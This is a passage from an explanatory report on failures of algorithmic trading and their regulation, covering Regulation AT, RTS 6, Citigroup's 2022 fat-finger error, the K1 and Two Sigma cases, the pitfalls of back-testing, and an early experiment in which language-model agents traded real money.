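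The SEC (2025) stated that it would have to issue a new proposal to return to any of these subjects. A new proposal seems unlikely soon. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* reports that the agency designated most of the proposals on its spring 2026 agenda as deregulatory. Those proposals fall under an executive order that tells agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one.

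### The dispute over source code

The CFTC tried to regulate trading firms more directly. In November 2015, it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, for futures markets. The rule would have required some firms that traded only their own money to register with the CFTC for the first time. It would also have required pre-trade controls at trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges, and set standards for developing and testing algorithms.

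The fiercest dispute was over source code, the instructions that programmers write. Firms would have had to keep a record of their code and every change to it, and the CFTC or the Department of Justice could have inspected it without a subpoena. The CFTC reasoned that code was a business record like any other and that investigators might need it to work out what had gone wrong.

Trading firms replied that their code was their most valuable secret. A thief who obtained a firm's code could run its strategies. The firms doubted that the government could keep the code safe, and hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected that the proposal would deprive firms of the legal protection that a subpoena gives them.

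In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. Its staff would need either a subpoena or a special request approved by a vote of the commissioners. The revised proposal also cut the layers of pre-trade controls from three to two, and only firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average would have faced the full requirements. Opponents still objected because a special request could bypass the courts.

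Source code can be very useful after a failure. At Knight, it would show that someone had moved the counter in 2005. But a government inspector reading the code beforehand probably would not have spotted the danger, since Knight's own programmers missed it. The fault also depended on which version each server was running, which the code alone would not show. An automatic limit on orders would have protected Knight without anyone outside the firm seeing its code.

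The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted three short principles in its place that December. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They must apply their own pre-trade controls to every electronic order and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

The CFTC argued that detailed requirements would become outdated as technology changed, and that exchanges were better able to adapt their controls. Critics, including Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who dissented, thought the principles added little to what exchanges already did. The principles also place the duty on exchanges, not trading firms. An exchange can block an order that is too large, but in 2012 the exchanges that received Knight's small child orders could not tell that the parent orders had already been filled.

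### Europe's more detailed rules

The European Union's rules are much more detailed. They have applied since January 2018 and rest on Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on securities trading. A technical standard called RTS 6 explains what trading firms have to do. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) notes that the rules cover any trading in which a computer algorithm determines more about an order than where to send it. SMARS would probably have been covered because it also chose the size of child orders.

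Firms must test new algorithms, and any major changes to old ones, away from the live market. They must then introduce these under preset limits, such as on the number of shares traded or exchanges used. A firm's systems must also be able to handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. A stress test of this kind might have revealed that Knight's monitoring tool was too slow.

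Every firm needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any exchange. Someone has to decide to use it, and it doesn't undo completed trades. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked that information when positions built up in the 33 Account.

RTS 6 requires automated controls as well as human oversight. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* lists the required pre-trade controls, which include limits on prices, order sizes and the number of messages. Another control counts how often a strategy has executed. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated person turns it back on. Power Peg's fault was endless repetition, so this control would probably have stopped it if Knight had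 applied it to the router and set a sensible limit. Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

Under EU rules, each firm must assess its compliance once a year and write a validation report, which senior management must approve. This resembles the American review and certification. The EU also treats secrecy differently from Regulation AT. Its regulators can ask a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits and tests, so they can learn what the system is supposed to do without requiring every firm to hand over its code.

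RTS 6 names the controls that firms need, which makes a missing one easier to notice. The Knight case shows the advantage of this detail, because the American rule required "reasonably designed" controls and Knight's staff disagreed about what their own review procedures called for. One objection to detailed rules is that they age quickly, and MiFID II and RTS 6 predate the widespread use of AI in trading and do not mention it.

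Detailed rules have not produced uniform practice either. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the national regulators it coordinates examined pre-trade controls across the EU and found that firms applied and managed them in different ways, and not always robustly. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* dates this work to 2024 and calls it a follow-up to the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which began with a Citigroup order. CMS dates the work to 2022.

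ESMA responded in February 2026 with a briefing for national regulators. It recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader about an unusual order, in addition to the compulsory "hard blocks", which stop it. ESMA says firms should use data to set the thresholds and keep statistics on how often the blocks are triggered. Those statistics could help expose a limit like Merrill's that almost never stops an order. ESMA also asks firms that use AI to cover that use in their annual self-assessments.

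A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to switch it off without asking the supplier. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding. Non-binding guidance is one way to deal with ageing rules, because a regulator can revise it faster than lawmakers can revise a directive. However, firms may find it easier to ignore.

### Ten British firms and two attestations

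The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and in 2025 the FCA published a review of how ten firms, ranging from small to large, comply with it. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings about specific points. Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes that the FCA had told the chief executives of such firms in August 2023 that these controls were a priority.

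The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review, in 2018. Some firms had external auditors check them, which often led to further improvements. Most firms had clearly defined what counts as a material change to an algorithm, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. Looking for these errors is valuable because a seemingly minor change can be dangerous, as when Knight moved its counter in 2005.

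The weaknesses were mostly in management and testing. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced technology or the training of compliance staff. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithms to challenge the traders. Some tests covered too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, sometimes without a good understanding of how the supplier had developed them. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large number of alerts about possible market abuse.

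The FCA gave feedback to all ten firms and required two of them to provide attestations. An attestation is a formal statement, usually from a senior manager, that the firm has done or will do what the regulator asked. The FCA disclosed the number in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its response to a freedom of information request. It had sent no further data requests since finishing the review, but it responded only about a month after publishing the results.

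The findings are encouraging, especially since all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. But the review started from documents the firms had written about themselves, and Knight had also concluded in its own documents that it complied. The FCA does not name the firms or say how many had each weakness, so outsiders can't tell whether "some firms" means two or six.

Britain is revising parts of the framework it inherited. National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes a 2026 proposal that would, among other things, remove a label for short sales from the records that RTS 6 requires. Comments are due by 6 November 2026. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a separate consultation in which the FCA proposes to revoke RTS 8. RTS 8 governs agreements in which algorithmic market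 makers commit to quoting prices for a minimum part of the trading day. Revoking it would lighten market makers' obligations but leave RTS 6's requirements for testing, pre-trade controls and kill switches in place.

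## Citigroup on 2 May 2022, when software carried out a trader's typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell shares worth $58 million but made a typing error that created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The software followed fixed rules, and the algorithm that sold the shares worked as its designers intended. Britain already required trading firms to have pre-trade controls and a kill switch. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) give the fullest accounts of the event and explain why the two British regulators fined the bank. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings.

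### One number in the wrong box

The trader's desk sold products whose value follows a share index. That morning a client asked to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares around the world. Citigroup would lose money on the deal if share prices fell, so the trader planned to hedge by selling some of the shares in the index, starting with $58 million of European shares outside Britain.

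A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was not working, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system. The trader could enter the size in dollars or in units of the index, and typed 58 million, the intended dollar amount, into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was more than 7,600 times too large.

The trader checked the total, but missing data made the check useless. The trader looked at only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true total. A blank field or an error message would have been much safer than a made-up price.

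### What each layer stopped

The basket contained orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries. It first had to pass the checks in the order management system. Whatever remained went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's electronic trading system, where an algorithm based on the volume-weighted average price split each parent order into child orders, to sell them over the rest of the day. The FCA's figures show how much got past each layer:

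| Layer | What it stopped | What it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Soft warnings in the order management system | Nothing | 349 orders, $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders | 58 orders, $248 billion | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Final confirmation box | Nothing | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Entry checks in CitiSmart | 7 orders, $7 billion | 284 orders, $189 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Nothing | 284 orders, $189 billion |
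| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 orders, $163 billion | 42 orders, $24.6 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | All remaining sales | $1.4 billion already sold |

Suspended orders had often already sold some shares, and 283 of the 284 orders had traded at least in part by the time of the cancellation. This is probably why the two values in the suspension row total $1.4 billion less than $189 billion.

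The hard blocks cancelled any order for a single stock that was worth more than $2 billion or exceeded 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. In theory, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without any order exceeding the $2 billion limit. CitiSmart rejected seven orders because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday, not because of their size.

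Most of the automatic suspensions apparently came from a limit on how fast the system sent messages. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 15% from where it was when the order arrived, but this affected only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

Citigroup's algorithm correctly carried out a wrong instruction, whereas Knight's router had turned correct orders into unwanted trades. Knight had few controls between its router and the exchanges, but Citigroup's automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. The algorithm's schedule also limited the sales, because it offered only a small part of each order at a time. Even so, the 42 orders still running were worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

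### Soft warnings and hard blocks

A trader can override the warning from a soft block, but not a hard block, which cancels the order. Citigroup's system listed both kinds in a single pop-up box, which showed 18 lines at a time. This basket triggered 711 warnings, and according to the PRA 65 of them were hard blocks. Reading them all at ten seconds a screen would have taken more than six minutes. The system allowed the trader to click "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, and the trader did so.

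One of the soft warnings applied to any basket with a total value above $100 million. It was the warning most likely to reveal the mistake, but it was at the bottom of the list. Because price data was missing, it gave no total and showed only that the value "cannot be found".

The layout of the box is only part of the explanation, because the trader also clicked "OK" on the next box, which plainly showed that 291 orders worth about $196 billion were about to go out. Traders who see many harmless warnings may get used to dismissing them all. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up about price limits on a $12.5 million basket, and explained that such pop-ups were frequent because of problems with market data. That warning was genuine. A software change meant for clients' orders had also put price limits on the bank's own trades, which slowed the sale and caused a minor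 loss.

A desk still has reason to prefer soft warnings, because a client's genuine order may be unusually large and a hard block would delay it until someone with enough authority raised the limit. If the order is a hedge for a $150 million position, a 1% price move against that position during the delay costs the bank $1.5 million.

Citigroup had lost $2.7 million in May 2018 after an exchange's hard limit blocked genuine orders. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which entered matching orders to buy and sell them at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the buy order in two and resubmitted 2 million shares in time for the closing auction, but the rest missed it. Nobody noticed until after the auction that the exchange had rejected the sell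 order. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, which fell back the next morning.

Cases like this count against tight hard limits, but not against a high one that only a mistake would reach. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. That limit would have cancelled the whole $444 billion basket, but the bank had never added it to the system in London. London also lacked a hard block on orders that were large relative to a stock's average daily trading volume. The bank had one, set at 95% of that volume, for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA concluded that this block would also have stopped every order in the basket.

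A limit that blocks baskets above $4 billion would still let through a mistaken one worth $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup sold, so a desk also needs soft warnings that people read.

After the error, an EU-wide review of pre-trade controls examined firms' use of both kinds of block (ESMA, 2024). The review exposed weaknesses but found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

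### Fourteen minutes of selling

CitiSmart began selling at 8:56:40 am. Within six seconds it had produced 284 alerts, one for each incoming order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The team that normally watched these alerts was short-staffed, with one job vacant for a year, and was on leave that day. At 8:48 it had handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders.

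The covering desk did not pass on the alerts, although the alerts showed that all the orders came from one trader. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the market, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. They did not realise that Citigroup was selling until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

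The trader discovered the error after opening a risk report at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report should have shown that Citigroup had a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices. Instead, it showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and that bet was growing quickly. The trader found the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. If the shares were sold at a steady rate, Citigroup sold roughly $350 million of them in those last three and a half minutes.

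Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error* describes a five-minute sell-off in Sweden's OMX Stockholm 30 index and chaos on exchanges from Paris to Warsaw. None of the mistaken orders traded in Poland, so the fall seems to have spread to markets where Citigroup had not sold. The British regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, while Germany's regulator said that Citigroup's failures had led to a flash crash, according to Banking Dive. The timing and size of the sales make the German regulator's account very plausible.

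The episode cost Citigroup $48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. This was a malfunction loss, even though the algorithm that placed the trades worked properly.

### Four years of warnings

The PRA had been criticising Citigroup's controls since 2018. In November 2020 it told the bank that it had too few pre-trade checks and other controls to prevent errors, and a year later it found that they still fell short. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders in Europe overrode soft blocks, including those in the order management system that later accepted the $444 billion basket, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market as a result. In November 2020 the auditors tested 31 controls on the trader's desk and found that only three were automated and only 61% were effective.

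In May 2021 Citigroup had a fault similar to Knight's. Its order router generated about 600 orders a second for a single stock, more than a million in total, until the exchange noticed and the bank's staff stopped them. Four months earlier, the bank had asked its technology team to switch off some of the router's checks because CitiSmart already performed them. A bug then also switched off the router's block on duplicate orders, and nobody noticed.

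Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors had found, and its own review in 2021 led to a list of 59 further improvements. But it tested its controls one system at a time, so no test followed an order from the trader's screen, past an overridden warning, through CitiSmart and out to an exchange.

Citigroup repaired its controls quickly after the error. Within three days it cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and it soon returned the price-move threshold to 5%. On 13 May it added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, like the one in New York.

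### Fines larger than the loss

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. Together the fines equalled about a quarter of the £242 million in revenue that this part of Citigroup's business earned across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2021.

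The FCA based the fine on the £480.8 million of revenue that desks using the order management system had earned since May 2013, when New York got its hard block, so the fine grew with each year that the basket limit was missing. The FCA took 15% of that revenue, reduced the result by 45%, mainly for the bank's repairs and cooperation and the PRA's separate fine, and then applied the discount.

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt subsidiary €12,975,000 (BaFin, 2024). The subsidiary had outsourced monitoring and managing its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades*, 2024). In response, Citigroup attributed the matter to "an individual error" (Zawya, *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*). The PRA agreed that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause but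 found that the bank's controls should have stopped it.

At the exchange rates of the time, the three fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss. In the American cases against Knight, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, each fine had been smaller than the firm's loss.

Neither British regulator could quantify any financial benefit that Citigroup had gained from its weak controls. A desire for speed doesn't easily explain the missing basket limit, since software can compare a total with a limit in a tiny fraction of a second, and the New York desk had traded with such a limit for nine years.

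## Funds that let a learned model choose the trades: K1 and Two Sigma

Citigroup's algorithm decided only how to sell shares that a person had told it to sell. Some investment funds also let a learned model choose what to buy and sell. These funds may trade only once a day, so they gain little from speed. They hope the model will forecast prices better than people do, or at least without emotion. When such a model loses money, it can be very hard to find out whether anything went wrong.

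### A supercomputer for reading the news

In March 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a member of a wealthy Hong Kong property family, had lunch in Dubai with Raffaele Costa, the founder of the investment firm Tyndaris. Bloomberg's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, which draws on court filings, reports that Costa described a fund that would manage money entirely by AI. Its system, K1, came from the Austrian company 42.cx. K1 would gauge investors' mood from news and social media, predict the price of US stock index futures, send orders to a broker, and adjust its strategy as it learned.

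According to *AI-powered investments* (2019), which the law firm Simmons & Simmons based on both sides' legal submissions, Li wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. Over the following months, Costa showed him simulations in which K1 made double-digit returns. Li eventually placed $2.5 billion under the system. He put in $250 million of his own cash and borrowed the rest through Citigroup, and the plan was to double the total over time.

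The account was important to Tyndaris, which otherwise had less than €1 billion in disclosed assets, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. Borrowing multiplied Li's gains and losses by ten, so a 1% loss on $2.5 billion, or $25 million, would take 10% of the cash he had put in.

### The trade of 14 February 2018

K1 began trading Li's money on 19 December 2017 and lost some of it in December and January. On the morning of 14 February it ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures through Goldman Sachs because it forecast that the index would rise. New figures then showed that American inflation had risen faster than expected, and the index fell. The index recovered within hours, but the position's stop-loss order had already triggered a sale after a 1.4% fall, and the fund lost $20.5 million, Bloomberg reports.

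A 1.4% fall on $1.5 billion is $21 million, so the stop-loss limited the loss to roughly the amount it allowed. Because of the borrowing, that was still about 8% of Li's cash. With no borrowing and an order one-tenth the size, he would have lost about $2 million.

Li's lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate". There is a reasonable argument for this view, because a threshold that suits a calm market can be too tight in a volatile one. A 1.4% fall may be a good reason to sell if the index usually moves 0.5% in a day, but if it often moves 1.5%, the same stop-loss will keep selling during ordinary dips. A looser stop-loss, however, loses more money when prices do not recover. At 3%, Li would have kept his position that day if the fall had stopped short of that level, but on a worse day he would have lost $45 million.

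Li halted the trading that month. His total loss was about $22 million, nearly all of it from that one trade.

### Two lawsuits and three accounts of K1

Tyndaris sued Li's investment company in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. The company countersued for about $23 million, claiming that Costa had exaggerated what K1 could do, so the case was at least as much about what Li had been told as about what the software had done.

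| Question | Li's side | Tyndaris's side |
|---|---|---|
| When would K1 trade? | At the best moments during the day | Once in the morning if the signal was clear, with more signals as a later aim |
| What would set the stop-loss? | K1 itself, every day, using factors such as volatility | People |
| What had Costa promised? | More than K1 could deliver | He never guaranteed a profit |

Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, gave a third account. He told Bloomberg that K1 was not designed to set stop-losses. It produced one kind of signal for entering a position and another for changing or leaving one. What to do with the signals was up to Tyndaris, he said: "I know I can detect sentiment. I'm not a trader."

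If Mattes was right, K1 combined a learned forecast with trading rules that people had chosen, much like the high-frequency systems that the Dutch regulator examined in 2022. The stop-loss that caused most of the damage would then have been a fixed rule.

Li's lawyers also claimed that Costa had linked K1's developers to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes said none of his scientific advisers had worked on Deep Blue, though one had developed a Soviet chess program in the 1960s. That adviser told Bloomberg he had given general advice but had not worked on K1. Even a real link to Deep Blue would have been weak evidence that K1 could trade well, because chess has fixed rules that a computer can simulate and a stock market does not.

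Bloomberg called the dispute the first known case of people going to court over investment losses caused by autonomous machines. The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). The High Court therefore never decided how K1 worked, whether Tyndaris had tested it properly or how much human intervention was appropriate.

### Why the best back-test misleads

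Simulations like those Costa showed Li, called back-tests, apply a strategy to past prices and calculate what it would have earned. The two sides disagreed about how thorough K1's back-testing had been, but even a careful back-test can mislead if it is the best of many.

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 strategies that guess at random whether the market will rise or fall each month, and tests them on the past 12 months. About 19 will be right in at least ten months, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will be right in 11 or 12. The researcher shows investors only the best strategy, and its record looks superb. But it is still guessing at random, so over the next 12 months it will be right about six times.

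Professional investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return (usually after subtracting the interest on a safe investment) divided by how much the return varies. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in roughly one year in six, and one with a ratio of 0 has no advantage at all. *VST* (2026), a paper on automated searches for trading strategies, gives a formula for the best result that luck alone should produce among *N* worthless strategies. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) explains how to adjust it for the length of the test. Together they give:

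Best annual Sharpe ratio ≈ [(1 − *γ*) × *Φ*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* × *Φ*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*))] ÷ √years

Here *γ* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *Φ*⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The results for strategies with no skill are:

| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
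| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years might reasonably impress an investor, but it is less impressive if the researcher tried 1,000 versions of the strategy. The figures in the table hold only if the strategies are unrelated. Researchers often test small variations of one idea, so there are fewer independent chances of a lucky result.

Choosing the strategy that did best on past data, and so mistaking luck for skill, is a form of overfitting. Learned models are especially prone to it because fitting one means searching a vast number of possible rules. A regression with 1,000 inputs, like the Dutch regulator's example, can match 250 days of prices perfectly even if every input is random noise. High-frequency firms can test their models on millions of events, but a system that trades at most once a day, as K1 did, produces only about 250 results a year.

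The usual precaution is to set some data aside and test the finished strategy on it. This helps only if the researcher does not then use the results to choose among strategies. *VST* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 on set-aside data for the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, but warns that choosing the 20 best inflated the figure.

*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) describes the shortfall with a "replication ratio", the fraction of the Sharpe ratio in the original data that survives on new data. If a back-test shows a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the replication ratio is 40%, the investor should expect 0.8. The paper finds that weak strategies lose a larger fraction of their Sharpe ratio than strong ones, so results from back-tests that look only moderately good may need to be reduced the most.

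Statisticians have developed several corrections. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), Halbert White published a test in 2000 that accounts for every strategy the researcher examined. In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced the deflated Sharpe ratio, which raises the standard of proof as the number of attempts grows. But a buyer can apply these corrections only if the seller reveals how many versions failed, and the seller has little reason to do so. Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, told Bloomberg that investors like him "can't judge the codes" and have to judge the fund's organisation and research capacity instead.

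No court established whether K1's simulations were overfitted. Its losses do not settle the matter either.

### Bad luck looks like a bad model

K1 traded Li's money for about two months. A good system, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and returns that followed a bell curve, would still lose money in about a third of two-month periods. A system with no skill would lose money in half of them, before costs. A two-month loss therefore makes it only slightly more likely that K1 had no skill.

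Confidence in a strategy grows very slowly as its record gets longer. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before a researcher can be 99.9% confident that its results are not noise, but for many kinds of investment, researchers have about 20 years at most. A less strict standard would require fewer years, but still far more than a client is likely to wait while losing money.

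Knight's malfunction was much easier to prove, because the router had traded far more shares than customers had ordered. K1's records would have shown a forecast, an order that matched it and a falling market. A forecasting system that worked properly would sometimes produce the same records.

An engineer might not be able to find out why K1 predicted that the index would rise, because a learned model's reasons may be spread over thousands of weights that mean nothing individually. Anthony Todd, the co-founder of Aspect Capital, a London fund manager, told Bloomberg that with such a model you "just can't explain why you are holding a position". His firm was testing AI strategies before using them to invest clients' money.

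### Two Sigma's unlocked parameters

In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma, a large investment manager in New York, over weak controls on its models. The models used data to forecast the prices of shares and other investments, and the firm traded on the forecasts for its clients, including some trades it should not have made. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings.

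Two Sigma approved models before using them, but researchers could change some of the parameters afterwards without further approval. A parameter is a number that controls how a model behaves, so changing one can have as much effect as rewriting code. According to the SEC's order, staff had recognised the danger by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. During that time a researcher altered more than a dozen models. As a result, some clients' funds lost money, while others earned more than they otherwise would have.

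American authorities identified the researcher as Jian Wu when they brought charges in September 2025. The SEC's civil complaint alleges that he claimed his models produced new forecasts but secretly changed the models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

Original models are valuable because the errors of unrelated models partly cancel out. If two unrelated models each have a Sharpe ratio of 1 and their returns vary equally, a fund that splits its money equally between them has a ratio of about 1.4. If the second model is a copy of the first, the ratio stays at 1. A firm that pays researchers for improving the whole portfolio therefore has good reason to reward new models but not copies.

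A copy can also distort the fund's trades. In a simplified example, a fund averages its models' forecasts and buys $1 million of a share for each 1% that it expects the price to rise. Model A forecasts a rise of 3% and model B a fall of 1%, so the average is a rise of 1% and the fund buys $1 million. A researcher then adds model C, which secretly copies A. The average becomes 1.67%, and the fund buys $1.67 million. If the share then rises or falls by 5%, the fund gains or loses about $83,000 instead of $50,000. The copy has made the fund bet more heavily on A, so whether clients gain or lose from the copy depends on whether A is right.

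This example would not look like a software fault. Every model produces a plausible forecast, and the fund buys the amount that its formula requires. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reports that employees began to uncover the scheme in 2023, when they noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with others than expected. They had to compare the models, because checking each forecast separately would probably not have exposed the copying.

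The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), also alleges that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once released. So a back-test can mislead the firm that runs it as well as an outside buyer. Prosecutors say that when Two Sigma began to investigate, Wu made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

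### The cost to Two Sigma and the charges against Wu

The SEC puts the harm to clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid. The firm also paid $90 million in civil penalties, bringing its total cost to at least $255 million. Prosecutors say Wu's inflated pay for one year came to about $23 million. Stempel reports that, according to the SEC, Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but has not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years.

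Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. The indictment charges him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. The SEC is suing him separately to make him give up his gains, pay a penalty and leave the industry. According to Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*, none of the allegations has been proven.

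Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) quotes a filing in which Wu blamed the firm's inadequate controls on "the dysfunction at Two Sigma" and traced this to a long feud between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. Two Sigma had itself disclosed that tensions were making it harder for employees to carry out important projects. Wu, who is accused of fraud, has an obvious interest in blaming his employer, but the SEC's order supports part of his account. The firm knew about the gap in its controls at least 21 months before the first alleged changes.

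The order does not depend on Wu being guilty. A careless researcher could have changed the same parameters by mistake, and requiring a second person's approval would have helped in either case. Knight lacked a similar check when its technician missed the eighth server.

### What counts as proof of a malfunction

At Two Sigma, the $165 million was a malfunction loss, although the software ran as its parameters specified. The firm had approved certain versions of the models but traded with others. The same failure of procedure produced extra profits in other funds. Measuring the harm required an estimate of what each fund would have earned with the approved settings. That is possible only if the firm has kept the approved version and the data that went into it.

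Even a rerun may not show whether someone secretly changed the model. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* points out that the same strategy can produce different results in different back-testing programs. If a rerun does not match the original trades, the cause may instead be a harmless difference in how two programs handle prices and costs.

Li's loss is harder to classify. If Costa had told him that people would set the stop-loss, the trade of 14 February was a market loss, because it was an intended bet that failed. If the agreed system was supposed to adjust the stop-loss to the market every day and did not, there is a good case for calling it a malfunction loss. The trades and prices are the same in both versions, so the classification depends on the agreement, which is why the parties argued about conversations and marketing as well as software.

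In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades, a Singapore court had to decide what a party knew when its trading program had made the deals. Because the program largely followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* doubts that this approach works for a learned model, whose programmer may be unable to explain a decision even afterwards.

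The client still has someone to hold responsible, because a fund manager generally has to use reasonable care and skill even if it bought the system from another firm. Simmons & Simmons expect that a manager may one day argue that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of responsibility, but they think the argument is unlikely to persuade a court soon. The same argument could arise over language-model agents.

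For K1, the possible defendants included the company that built the signals and the firm that sold the fund and decided how to trade on them. Li had also chosen to borrow nine-tenths of the money, which enlarged his loss more than any stop-loss setting did. Prosecutors treat Two Sigma as the victim of its researcher, Wu, while the SEC penalised it for failing to supervise him, and both can be right. Two Sigma repaid its clients without waiting for a criminal court to decide Wu's case.

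## Language-model agents trading real money in 2025 and 2026

K1's developers built it to trade, whereas a language-model agent relies on a general-purpose model that anyone can rent. Since autumn 2025, several companies have let such agents trade with real money in public. The best-known experiment is Alpha Arena, run by the American start-up Nof1.

### Six models with $10,000 each

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025 after 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 to trade without human intervention on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a cryptocurrency's price, never expire and let a trader take positions much larger than the money in the account.

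Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices and trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. The model could bet on a rise or a fall, or hold or close an existing position. It had to state the size and leverage of each bet, its confidence, and the prices at which it would take a profit or cut a loss. All six models got the same data and instructions. They had no news, no web search and no record of their earlier decisions beyond the positions they still held.

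On 19 October, a single answer from Claude opened a $67,000 position in an account worth a little over $10,000, buying 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 each. Claude set a stop-loss that would have cost it about $1,000. It then kept to its plan through 443 consecutive checks over nearly 16 hours, until bitcoin reached the target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. Bitcoin had risen by less than 3%, but the trade earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account.

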